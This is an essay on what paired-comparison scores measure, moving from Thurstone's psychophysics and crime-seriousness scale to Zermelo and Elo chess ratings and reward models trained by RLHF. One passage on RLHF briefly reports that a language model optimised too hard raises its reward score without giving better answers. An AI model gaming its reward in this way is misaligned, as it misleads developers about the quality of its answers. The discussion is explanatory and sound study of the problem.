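# Strength or taste: what paired-comparison scores measured in psychophysics, chess and consumer choice, and what they measure in reward models

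## What does a paired-comparison model estimate?

A paired comparison is a judgment or contest that shows only which of two items came out ahead. Someone lifts two weights and reports which feels heavier. One chess player beats another. A shopper chooses one brand of coffee over another. A labeller producing training data reads two answers from a language model and marks one as better. Nobody assigns a score in these cases, but with enough outcomes a statistician can estimate a number for each item, and these numbers often predict the next comparisons fairly well.

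In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published a model of how people compare impressions, and in 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a different one for chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it now carries their names. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses in wine tasting, journal citations, font selection, the marking of schoolwork and fights between chameleons. Economists and marketers use the same mathematics to estimate how much people value products. AI developers use it to build reward models, which are neural networks that learn from comparisons to score any response to a prompt. The scores are supposed to measure very different things in these fields, although the arithmetic is nearly the same.

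### The two formulas

The unobserved number that a model assigns to each item to explain the outcomes is its latent score. In the ratio form of the Bradley–Terry model, every item has a positive strength. Write a for the strength of item A and b for that of item B. Then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

An item of strength 3 wins three comparisons in four against an item of strength 1. The logistic form replaces each strength with its natural logarithm, so that s(A) = log a, and the same probability becomes

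P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50% and large positive numbers giving probabilities close to 100%. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The logistic form means that the logarithm of A's odds of beating B equals A's score minus B's.

Thurstone began from a picture of what happens in the judge. Each item produces an impression, the impression varies from one occasion to the next in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the item's score, and the item with the larger impression wins. Thurstone's term for the spread of the impressions is the discriminal dispersion. If every item has the same dispersion d and the impressions vary independently, then

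P(A beats B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (d√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 comes in because the judge compares two varying impressions, and their variances add.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and nobody has compared A with C. Those percentages are odds of 3 and 1.5. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, or 81.8% of the time. In the logistic form, with C set at zero, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.50. Thurstone's model uses the normal curve instead, so a 75% win rate corresponds to 0.674 standard deviations and 60% to 0.253. Their sum, 0.928, corresponds to a win rate of about 82.3%.

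The two predictions differ by half a percentage point. Even if the first two win rates were known exactly, it would take about 23,000 comparisons of A with C for a gap that small to equal two standard errors. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice, and Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, treats a family of Thurstone-type models and the conditions under which they are "empirically indistinguishable". So a good fit is poor evidence that impressions follow a normal curve, or that there are impressions at all. People mostly choose between the formulas for convenience, and the logistic one is easier to compute.

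The models still restrict which win rates can occur together. If A beat C only 60% of the time, no set of scores would reproduce all three win rates under either formula. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for Bradley–Terry: exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The original win rates meet this condition, since log 3 + log 1.5 − log 4.5 = 0. Real data seldom meet it exactly, but practitioners fit the model anyway and get scores that are a best approximation.

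### What comparisons leave open

Both formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine a zero point. Software usually sets one by centring the scores on zero, so a zero or negative score does not mean that an item is worthless or bad.

Reward-model scores are less constrained. Labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states this as a formal proposition. If a poem scores 2 and an explanation of tax law scores 1, and they are responses to different prompts, the comparisons alone give no reason to rank the poem higher.

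The unit is also arbitrary. In Thurstone's formula, doubling all the scores and the dispersion leaves every probability unchanged, so the data determine only the size of a score gap relative to the noise. In the example, A stands about 0.95 dispersions above B. The same freedom is harder to see in the Bradley–Terry model because the model fixes the noise in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the standard reward model as the special case in which the spread of the logistic noise equals 1. If the judges in the example became twice as consistent, A would beat B at odds of 9 instead of 3, and the fitted gap would double from 1.10 to 2.20, although neither A nor B had changed. A large gap can therefore mean that two items are far apart or that the judges were consistent.

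Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, quote the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who complained that using variability to equalise the units of a scale "smacks of a kind of magic". They replied that the normal curve is a testable assumption. They worked this out for a related method in which judges sort items into ordered categories. Anyone can stretch a scale until the judgments of one item look normal, but usually no single stretching makes the judgments of every item look normal at once. This seems to show that the shape of the noise is not arbitrary, but their own derivation still leaves the origin and unit of the scale as free choices.

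Fixing the origin and unit takes another kind of judgment. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two extra labels per response are enough, each recording whether the response clears a threshold. If 84% of judgments put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, its average score is at the upper threshold and its spread equals the distance between the two. Someone still has to choose the thresholds. In the paper's experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the origin and unit came from those models' scales.

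### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model applies the logistic formula to text. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, developers collect prompts, pairs of responses to each prompt, and a labeller's choice from each pair. They take a language model and attach a small output layer that reads its internal state at the end of a response and returns a single number, r. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

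−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over the dataset. When the network gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. When it puts the chosen response ahead by 1.10, which amounts to predicting the labeller's choice with 75% confidence, the loss falls to 0.29, and when it puts the chosen response behind by 1.10 the loss rises to 1.39. Minimising this quantity is the same thing as finding the Bradley–Terry scores that make the labellers' choices most probable. Teaching slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the basic calculation as ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The main departure from older practice is that Zermelo's method gives each player a free number of its own, whereas a reward model computes the number from the text, and can therefore score responses that no labeller has ever seen.

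Developers then use the scores to train a second network, the language model that people will use. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring kinds of response. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what developers want, and explains that they have to restrain the optimisation because a language model optimised too hard will raise its score without giving better answers. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a correct answer directly, and they rely on comparisons for what they cannot check that way.

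### Many derivations of one formula

The formula can be derived in too many ways for its derivation to settle what the score means. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations, and the score is a different sort of thing in each.

Some derivations of the Bradley–Terry model start from choice. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce assumed that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available (a property now called the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Bradley–Terry then follows for any pair, and the score is a tendency to be chosen. Other derivations keep Thurstone's assumption that a true strength is observed with error, and change only the shape of the error. If a sensation is the average of many small signals, the errors are normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of those signals, the errors typically follow an extreme-value,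 or Gumbel, distribution, which gives exactly Bradley–Terry.

The maximum-entropy derivation assumes nothing about judges or sensations. It starts with a record of who met whom and how many times each competitor won, and requires only that each competitor's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Many tables of probabilities satisfy this requirement. The one with the greatest entropy, roughly the one that assumes least beyond the win totals, is the Bradley–Terry table. The scores appear as Lagrange multipliers, the quantities that enforce each constraint in the calculation, and the derivation gives them no other meaning. Luce doubted that entropy had much to do with how people choose.

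In a scoring race, by contrast, a team's strength is a rate that a spectator could measure with a watch. Two teams score goals at random, each at its own constant rate, and the first to score wins. The probability that A wins is A's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the ratio form again, with strength measured in goals per minute. Psychologists have used the same mathematics to model a race between two responses in a person's mind. If a team needs many goals to win instead of one, the formula approaches Thurstone's.

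Bradley (1965), one of the model's namesakes, derived it from several different starting assumptions in *Another interpretation of a model for paired comparisons*, and thought some of them described how people decide better than others did. Hamilton and colleagues reasonably take the number of derivations as a sign that the model is widely useful, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret. A good fit would lend some support to the premise behind a formula if there were only one, but when the formula follows from twenty unrelated premises, a good fit supports none of them in particular. Estimation doesn't use the reasons an item won either, because once the schedule of comparisons is given, the only fact about an item that affects the fitted scores is how many comparisons it won.

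### Three things the noise can be

If A beats B 75% of the time, something has to account for the other 25%, and there are at least three candidates.

A may win 75% of comparisons with B because judges make mistakes. A is heavier, or better, but they get it wrong one time in four. The cause may instead be variation in performance. A is the stronger chess player, but B plays better in a quarter of their games and deserves to win those. Or people may differ, with three-quarters preferring A and a quarter preferring B, and each would give the same answer if asked again. In all three cases, the odds are 3 and the score gap is 1.10.

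Asking the same person the same question repeatedly would help to separate that person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. A typical preference dataset does not allow this, since each record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a stronger result that when annotators differ in what they prefer, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types among them, and rankings of three or more responses are needed.

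Modellers therefore tend to settle the question by assumption. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions of Bradley–Terry in which all annotators share one set of scores and each has a trust parameter, which is positive for a reliable annotator, zero for an uninformative one and negative for one who systematically reverses the right answer. These models treat disagreement as error, so they would presumably treat someone with a consistent minority taste as reversing the right answer. Fang and colleagues assume instead that people's preferences really diverge, and object that the standard model can represent a split vote only by shrinking the gap between two responses. As a result, a response that everyone slightly favours can end up with the same lead as one that divides people into two firm camps.

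Real labels surely mix all of this. *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, differences in expertise and disagreement about values. Habits also affect labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that a systematic bias towards familiar formats or short answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, in which case the fitted reward includes the bias.

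### Quality or taste

How we interpret the noise goes along with how we interpret the score. On the quality reading, the score estimates how good a response is, which judges can be mistaken about. The taste reading treats the score as a summary of what the judges prefer, with no further fact that would make the score right or wrong.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) draws a related distinction among three roles that annotators may play. They may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is true. They may have authority, as representatives of a wider population, to settle how a system should behave. Or they may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. Evidence about facts fits the quality reading, and authority fits most naturally with the taste reading. Extension is an odd case, because annotators can be wrong, but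 only about what the designers would have said. Evidence about what a community finds offensive is another odd case, because the fact to get right is about other people's attitudes.

Coyne argues that if annotators' judgments are evidence about facts, a developer should look for expert annotators and can take agreement between them as a sign that they are converging on the facts. If annotators have authority instead, the developer should recruit a representative sample and has no particular reason to expect them to agree.

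The taste reading holds only if the judges have preferences to summarise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding any opinion, especially on questions of value. In their analysis of two datasets, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

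The field's terms don't settle whether the scores measure quality or taste. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the model as comparing latent "quality" scores, Stanford uses "strength" and "utility" for the same parameter, and Lambert uses both "human preferences" and "quality score". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and also that a labeller may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. If 75% of labellers choose a confident answer containing a mistake over a hesitant one that is correct, the trained model will score the confident answer about 1.10 higher. That score accurately records what most of these labellers like, but as a measure of quality it is an error that better labellers would have prevented.

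## Did Thurstone measure something in the object or in the judge?

When most labellers prefer a confident answer that contains a mistake, someone can look up the fact and show that they chose badly. The oldest paired-comparison experiments had a similar check. A person lifted two weights and said which was heavier, and the experimenter, who knew what both weighed, marked the answer right or wrong. Thurstone kept the comparisons but dropped the physical measurement, so he could measure only how things seemed to his judges, as he openly acknowledged.

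### Weights and sensations

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to the physical stimuli that cause them, had two main laws before Thurstone. Weber's law concerns how well people can tell stimuli apart. If someone can pick the heavier of 100 and 110 grams three times out of four, the law predicts the same success with 200 and 220 grams, because the ratio of the weights is the same. Fechner's law concerns the strength of the sensation, and makes it proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus:

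S = K log R

R is the physical magnitude, S is the strength of the sensation and K is a constant. Going from 100 to 200 grams should then feel like as big a step as going from 200 to 400.

Psychologists often treated Weber's law and Fechner's law as a single "Weber–Fechner law", but Thurstone separated them in *Three Psychophysical Laws*. Weber's law relates physical magnitudes to how often people judge them correctly, without reference to sensation. Fechner's law, which says that sensation grows with the logarithm of magnitude, could hold for a person who never made a mistake. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone invented six stimuli, each 10% larger than the one before, and assumed that sensation grew with the square of magnitude. He also assumed that larger stimuli produced more variable impressions, by just enough that people could tell any two neighbours apart 75% of the time. Weber's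 law holds for this series, but Fechner's doesn't. Inferring how far apart two things seem from how often people can tell them apart therefore requires an assumption about variability.

When people compare weights, the spread in their answers looks like ordinary measurement error. *On Errors of Observation*, from this older tradition, equates the error in the "method of right and wrong cases" with the error of observation in physics, and attributes it to conditions that never repeat exactly. Even if the weight stays nearly the same, as it may, the way a person lifts it always differs.

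Even when a stimulus can be measured physically, the experimenter has to choose which physical variable to use. Thurstone's example is a set of circles that people compare for size, with instructions that don't explain whether size means diameter or area. He was wrong to think that Fechner's law could not hold for both. Area grows with the square of the diameter, and the logarithm of a squared number is twice the logarithm of the number, so a scale that is logarithmic in diameter is also logarithmic in area. But his underlying worry still holds, because an experimenter who is free to choose the physical variable can choose whichever one makes the law fit.

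### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's own law leaves the physical magnitude out. It is the general form of his model of varying impressions, and lets each item have its own discriminal dispersion, σ. He called an impression a discriminal process, so as not to commit himself on whether it was mental or physiological, and an item's latent score its scale value, S. For two items,

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

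Here x₁₂ is the proportion of judgments in favour of item 1, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. The correlation between the two items' deviations within a single judgment is r, and the square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described two effects that would move r away from zero. A judge in a generous mood may see more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. If both dispersions are 1 and A beats B 75% of the time, the gap between them on the scale is 0.95 when r is zero, 0.67 when r is 0.5 and 1.17 when r is −0.5.

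The equation is unsolvable if every pair has its own r, because each new observation adds an unknown. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively more assumptions.

In Case I, a single judge compares every pair many times, and r is the same for all pairs. One item's scale value serves as the zero and its dispersion as the unit. That leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n items, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions gives one equation. Solving for the unknowns requires at least five items, which give nine unknowns and ten equations.

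Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once. This saves a lot of work, but the dispersion, which in Case I is the variation in one person's judgments, now also includes differences between people, even if each of them would always give the same answer. Thurstone thought it probably safe to assume that a group's impressions of a weight follow the normal curve. He was less sure about handwriting, and he made an exception for groups split by prejudice.

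Cases III and IV set r to zero and then require the dispersions to be similar. Case V assumes they are equal, which gives the simple formula that people now usually call the Thurstone model. Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test.

Thurstone was just as cautious about the scale itself, which he called "at best an artificial construct". He wrote that if it had any physical reality, nobody had the remotest idea what it was like. He defined the scale so that a single judge's impressions vary normally on it, rather than assuming that they do. One can still test whether the same spacing works for every item at once, as in Adams and Messick's reply to Stevens.

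In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone argued that because his law of comparative judgment contains no physical magnitude, there can be "no objective criterion" of whether a judgment is correct. The proportions are only proportions of similar judgments. If 75% of judges find A more excellent than B, nothing in the law makes the other 25% mistaken. Thurstone still used the language of error when he applied the method to crimes. He called the dispersions "standard errors of observation" and wrote of a "true" difference between two offences, by which he meant the average difference.

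Giving up the physical scale also let Thurstone apply the method to anything that people compare, and in later years he used it on menus, elections and economic utility.

### Nineteen offences

Crime was a good subject for a first trial because people readily call one offence worse than another, but no instrument measures how bad either is. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone listed 19 offences, including vagrancy, smuggling, forgery, rape and homicide, and printed all 171 possible pairs. He had 266 students at the University of Chicago underline the more serious offence in every pair, guessing if they had to. He supplied definitions because some students in a preliminary run had not known the terms.

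Thurstone used "seriousness" to mean seriousness "as judged", and he added that the students' judgments might be quite wrong by some objective standard. So he did not deny that crimes could have a seriousness independent of those judgments, but his method made no use of it.

To find the scale values, he treated all the dispersions as equal for the time being, converted each proportion into its x, and summed the results for each offence. Vagrancy came out as the least serious and became the zero. He then went back and estimated a separate dispersion for every offence. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. With r at zero,

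x = (2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94

On the normal curve, 0.94 corresponds to 83%, and 82% of the students had underlined seduction. The prediction depends partly on the separate dispersions. Thurstone's unit was the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, so if all the dispersions had been equal, he would have divided 0.711 by 1 and predicted 76%.

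Thurstone had used the 82% in calculating the scale, so this was not strictly a forecast. But 19 scale values and 19 dispersions had to account for all 171 such figures. The scale fit many pairs more closely than this one, though it missed some by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. Thurstone considered this as close a fit as anyone could expect from 266 people. That seems about right, if perhaps a little generous, since chance alone would put one or two pairs off by 8 points.

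The scale order contradicted the students' direct vote on one pair. When they compared homicide with rape, 56% called homicide worse, but rape had the higher scale value. An offence's scale value depends on its comparisons with all the others, and rape must have been judged worse than the rest by wider margins. Thurstone suggested that the discrepancy might be due to unreliable data. With 266 voters, 56% is almost exactly two standard errors from an even split, so chance could still explain it.

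If the result had held up with ten thousand students, though, someone would have had to decide whether the direct vote or the scale values gave the group's view. If seriousness is whatever the group would say when it has to choose, the direct vote is the better measure. A scale value estimates a quantity behind the votes, and anyone who lets it overrule a vote has already assumed that this quantity exists.

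The students also placed all four sex offences on the list above every property offence. That ranking seems to reflect the attitudes of students in Chicago in the 1920s as well as the nature of offences such as seduction and forgery.

### One number, two descriptions

Thurstone soon turned this into a principle. *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (Thurstone, 1929) argued that measuring people's attitude to an object and measuring the object's psychological value are identical operations, "the two faces of the same thing." If a group places gambling at 1.2 on a scale of seriousness, a sociologist may use the 1.2 to describe how the group feels about gambling, and a legislator may use it to describe how bad the group considers gambling. On this account, a scale value belongs to an object and a group together, and it can change when either of them does.

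Thurstone's own experiments support this. His 1952 lecture *The Measurement of Value* describes giving high school students in small Illinois towns a list of offences to judge before and after they saw a film about a gambler's life. They judged gambling much more serious afterwards, although gambling itself had not changed. In many such experiments, only half of the effect had worn off six months later. The effect was very slight at a high school in Chicago, and Thurstone guessed that one more film made little difference to children who saw so many.

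In *The Measurement of Social Attitudes*, Thurstone described a study in which several hundred students considered pairs from a list of 20 nationalities and chose the one in each pair they would rather associate with. He said that the scale values described the students as much as the nationalities, and that Italian or Russian students would undoubtedly produce radically different ones. He also proposed to measure a group's intolerance by how far apart its scale values were. That measure seems unreliable, because if half of a group strongly prefers A to B and the other half strongly prefers B to A, the two scale values coincide and the group appears tolerant.

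Critics objected that a different question might have produced a different scale. Thurstone tested this with 1,500 forms and five wordings, including whom the student would rather have as a neighbour or see a sister marry. The 20 nationalities came out in the same order every time. He concluded that the scale measured a general like or dislike, and remarked that a student halfway through the form might have forgotten which question it asked. He did expect a different scale from a question about which nationality was taller. The result suited Thurstone because he wanted to measure attitudes, but it would worry anyone who wanted the answer to a specific question, since judges can end up answering a simpler one about what they like.

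Thurstone went further with works of art than he had with crimes. In the 1952 lecture, he said that what goes on in the viewer's mind entirely determines aesthetic value. This view of art is a strong form of the taste reading, and the law of comparative judgment neither requires nor supports it.

Judges' attitudes do not always affect the numbers, however. In *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, Hinckley had people sort 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans into 11 piles by how high or low a position each expressed, whether or not they agreed with it. This was sorting rather than paired comparison, but it bears on the same question. The scale values from white students with hostile views and white students with friendly views correlated at 0.98, and those from the hostile white students and Black students at 0.935. People who disagree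 about whether a statement is true can evidently agree on how high or low a position it expresses, and in that case it makes sense to treat the number as a fact about the statement.

Hinckley's exclusions may have inflated the agreement. He removed everyone who had put 30 or more cards in one pile, assuming they had sorted carelessly, and observed that Black participants did this especially often. But someone with strong views might well find many of the statements equally offensive, in which case the exclusions removed some of the effect he was looking for.

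### The grocery clerk

Hinckley wanted his judges to set their feelings aside and attend to the statements. Experimenters in the older psychophysics often had the reverse problem. They wanted subjects to report their sensations, but the subjects reported their beliefs about the object instead. The psychologist Edward Titchener called this the stimulus error, as Hatfield explains in *The Stimulus Error and Experimental Design*. In an 1889 experiment, the psychologist Götz Martius had to direct people's attention to the apparent sizes of rods at various distances, because people normally attend to the actual sizes.

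Thurstone's example was a grocery clerk who can judge the weight of a bag of sugar. If asked how heavy the bag feels, the clerk will probably answer with an estimate of its weight.

The term "stimulus error" treats as a mistake what most people would call good judgment. The clerk, who knows sugar and can allow for an awkward bag, is an ideal judge for a shopkeeper but spoils the data for a psychologist who is scaling perceived magnitudes. Hatfield points out that other psychologists dropped the word "error" and treated the two kinds of report as responses to two kinds of instruction, which seems more sensible. Feest, in *Stimulus Error and the Red Herring of Introspection*, finds another sense of the term in Titchener, the experimenter's own error of trusting people to report their experiences reliably. Feest also recounts that Titchener and the Gestalt psychologists, who rejected the idea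 that an experience is built from elements matching those of the stimulus, effectively accused each other of the stimulus error.

This did not trouble Thurstone much. When he asked his fellow psychologists which cylinder was heavier, he added a joking apology to Edwin Boring, who had written about the stimulus error, in which a judge reports a physical magnitude instead of an impression. Thurstone thought the problem seldom arose with social values, because in general they have no physical magnitude to report. But a judge can also report other facts instead of an impression. A student who knew the penal code could have underlined the crime in each pair that carried the longer sentence, and the completed form would have looked like any other.

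### Checking judgments against each other

Thurstone had no balance to check the judgments against, so he had to test them against one another. Throughout the list, the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C should equal the distance from A to C, within sampling error. In 1929 he wrote that no quantitative description counts as measurement unless it satisfies this condition. In his introduction to a collection of his papers, also called *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled looking for a theory that would let him erase some of the proportions from a table and reconstruct them from the rest. The unit of such a scale was "frankly subjective", but the scale could still fail a test of consistency.

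Some versions failed. For *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone tried a simpler spacing, in which the distance between two impressions depended directly on how rarely they occurred with a given stimulus. He gave the idea up because the distances changed when he calculated them from another stimulus. In the crimes study he considered a rectangular distribution, in which all impressions within some range are equally likely. Under that distribution, plotting the students' votes with one offence as the standard against their votes with another as the standard would have given a straight line, but it did not. He also proposed converting the votes into x values and plotting them the same way. A straight line would then support the normal curve, and a slope of 1 would support equal dispersions.

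Thurstone claimed too much for the test in one respect, which was that only one shape of distribution could make all the spacings agree. The logistic curve would pass almost as well, because it is hard to distinguish from the normal curve with only a few hundred judges.

A more serious limit is that people can be consistent in a shared mistake. Suppose that people who lift boxes always find a small box heavier than a large one of the same weight. Their comparisons could fit Thurstone's law perfectly, and every distance could add up, but the scale would still be wrong about weight. The experimenter could discover the error by weighing the boxes, but there is no independent measure of how serious a crime is. A good fit is evidence that the students' votes lie on a single scale, but it leaves open whether that scale reflects anything beyond their opinions.

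In *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, Thurstone compared attitudes to physical quantities. He wrote that nobody observes the true temperature of a room or the true volume of a glass paperweight, and that we infer the truth only from the agreement of several indicators. The comparison is fair up to a point, but one can find the paperweight's volume by two quite different methods, with a ruler or from the water it displaces. Agreement between those methods is much stronger evidence than agreement among 171 answers on one questionnaire, where a single bias can affect every answer at once.

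Thurstone also believed that an attitude scale could be wrong about the person. People lie or say what is polite, and he warned that a man's words and actions may both misrepresent what he feels. So the measurement could be right or wrong, depending on a fact about the judge.

In *Pseudo-Mathematics in the Mental and Social Sciences*, Johnson denied that any of this was measurement and mentioned Thurstone by name. Johnson compared it to the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond by which ones scratch which. Any other rising series of numbers would rank them equally well. Johnson thought that real measurement requires a way to combine objects, as when two weights in one pan of a balance show their sum, and that attitudes can't be combined in a similar way.

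The crime scale certainly has no such operation. Its zero is only where Thurstone put vagrancy, so it is meaningless to say on this scale that one offence is twice as serious as another. But Johnson's criteria are too strict to settle the matter. Johnson says they exclude perceived brightness, and they would also exclude Celsius temperature, because combining two cups of water at 20 degrees does not produce water at 40. Thurstone needed only the distances between crimes to add up, and the students' votes gave him some evidence that they did.

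### The crime scale since 1927

If scale values depend on the group as much as on the object, they should change when the group does. Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, returned to the crime scale, and Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same 171 pairs and the same definitions to 260 college students in the late 1990s. The correlation between Stone's scale values and those of 1927 was 0.51. Bootlegging was the largest outlier, unsurprisingly, since Prohibition was in force when Thurstone's students rated it. On Stone's chart, which runs from 0 for vagrancy to 100 for the most serious offence, seduction fell from about 70 in 1927 to below 40 in both the 1966 survey and Stone's own. Homicide replaced rape as the most serious offence in both later surveys.

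The figures suggest that students' perceptions changed a good deal, although Stone called their stability surprising. A correlation of 0.51 means that the 1927 values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the later ones, whereas two random samples of this size from one unchanged population should agree almost perfectly. The correlation is a loose estimate because it rests on only 19 offences, but chance does not explain how far seduction and bootlegging fell.

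The change doesn't show that either generation was mistaken. Seduction may always have been a lesser offence that the students of the 1920s overrated. Or its seriousness may depend only on how people regard it, in which case it became less serious as they came to mind it less. The two sets of scale values would be the same in either case.

In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988), eighty students compared all pairs of ten offences, both by choosing the more serious and by stating how much more serious it was. The pooled answers fitted Thurstone's model excellently, and the scales resembled the earlier ones. Borg then examined the students one at a time and found that 69% of the averaged data combined the answers of distinct subgroups, whose members divided the offences into sets that could not be compared with each other in seriousness.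 Borg concluded that the scale is a "population lawfulness", a regularity in the votes of the whole group. Thurstone had set out to measure the seriousness of crimes "in the minds of the 266 students", but a scale can fit a group's votes very well even if few of its members have that scale in mind.

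## In what sense does a chess rating measure real strength?

The rules of chess decide who won a game, even if every spectator preferred the loser's play. Thurstone's scale of crimes, by contrast, depends on what its judges think of crimes. Chess scores are calculated from wins with almost the same arithmetic as Thurstone's, yet it seems natural to say that a chess score estimates something about the player, and that someone can be stronger than their rating.

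### Zermelo's unbalanced tournaments

If every player meets every other equally often, an organiser can rank them by counting wins, with a draw as half a win. As David and Edwards (2001) explain in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, Zermelo was especially concerned with tournaments that lack this balance. One example is an unfinished tournament, where the leader may have met only the weakest opponents so far.

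According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo asserted the ratio formula without deriving it from a theory of how people play chess. He did derive a way to estimate the players' strengths, by finding the values that make the actual results most probable. This method, called maximum likelihood, was still a new idea in the 1920s.

The calculation starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. Each player's new strength is

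wins / Σ (games against an opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength))

where the sum runs over all the opponents that the player has met. Suppose A has won three games out of four against B, B has won three out of four against C, and A and C have not played. Starting from strengths of 1 for everyone, the first correction gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the second gives 1.875, 0.94 and 0.375. The strengths eventually settle in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, so A should beat C nine times in ten.

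The method fails for a player who has won every game, because raising that player's strength always makes the results more probable. It fails for the same reason if one group of players has won every game against another group. Zermelo showed how to divide such a tournament into parts that can each be solved. He also proved that in a balanced tournament the estimated strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Its winner, the mathematician and former world champion Emanuel Lasker, wrote to him in appreciation.

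### Elo's ratings

Arpad Elo, an American physicist, took charge of reviewing the United States Chess Federation's rating system in 1959. Glickman notes that Elo did not cite Zermelo's paper and may not have known it. Elo's starting point was closer to Thurstone's. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumed that a player has good and bad days, with performances normally distributed around an average level. He set the standard deviation at 200 points, the traditional width of a class of players.

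The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200√2, or 283 points. A 200-point lead is 0.71 of that standard deviation, so the normal curve gives the favourite an expected score of 0.76. This is the same model as Thurstone's Case V, with performances in place of impressions.

The logistic version of the formula is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R is a rating and E is the expected score. A 400-point lead makes the odds ten to one. A 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which again gives 0.76. Since a draw counts as half, this is an average score and not strictly a chance of winning.

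After a game, each player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how quickly ratings respond to new results, and Elo thought it should range between 10 and 32. With K = 20, a favourite with an expected score of 0.76 gains 4.8 points by winning and loses 5.2 points by drawing. If the underdog wins, the favourite loses 15.2 points and the underdog gains 15.2.

This rule is also a small step towards the Bradley–Terry scores that best explain the results. Let S be 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses. The logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the result is

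S log E + (1 − S) log(1 − E)

This quantity changes at the rate S − E as A's score s(A) rises, and at the rate −(S − E) as B's score rises. Moving each score a small step in the direction that increases the quantity therefore gives Elo's update. One unit of s is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 rating points, so K = 20 means a step size of 0.115. (With Elo's own normal curve, the exact step contains a further factor that changes slowly with the gap.) *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) defines the settled Elo scores as the ones that minimise the average of the same quantity with its sign reversed. Developers train reward models with the same loss. Because K stays fixed, a chess rating never settles completely, which helps it follow players who improve or decline.

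The normal and logistic curves give similar expected scores when the rating gap is small, but the choice between them matters when it is large. For a 750-point gap, the logistic formula gives the favourite an expected score of 98.7% and the normal curve gives 99.6%, which Elo's table rounds up to 100%. As a result, according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a grandmaster rated 2650 who plays someone rated 1900 under the rules of FIDE, the world chess federation, gains no points for a win and loses 5 for a draw.

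### Forecasting games

A chess rating can be tested against new results each time the player enters a tournament, usually against different opponents, whereas Thurstone's scale only had to fit the votes he had used to construct it. Elo considered forecasting a player's future results the only valid test of a rating system.

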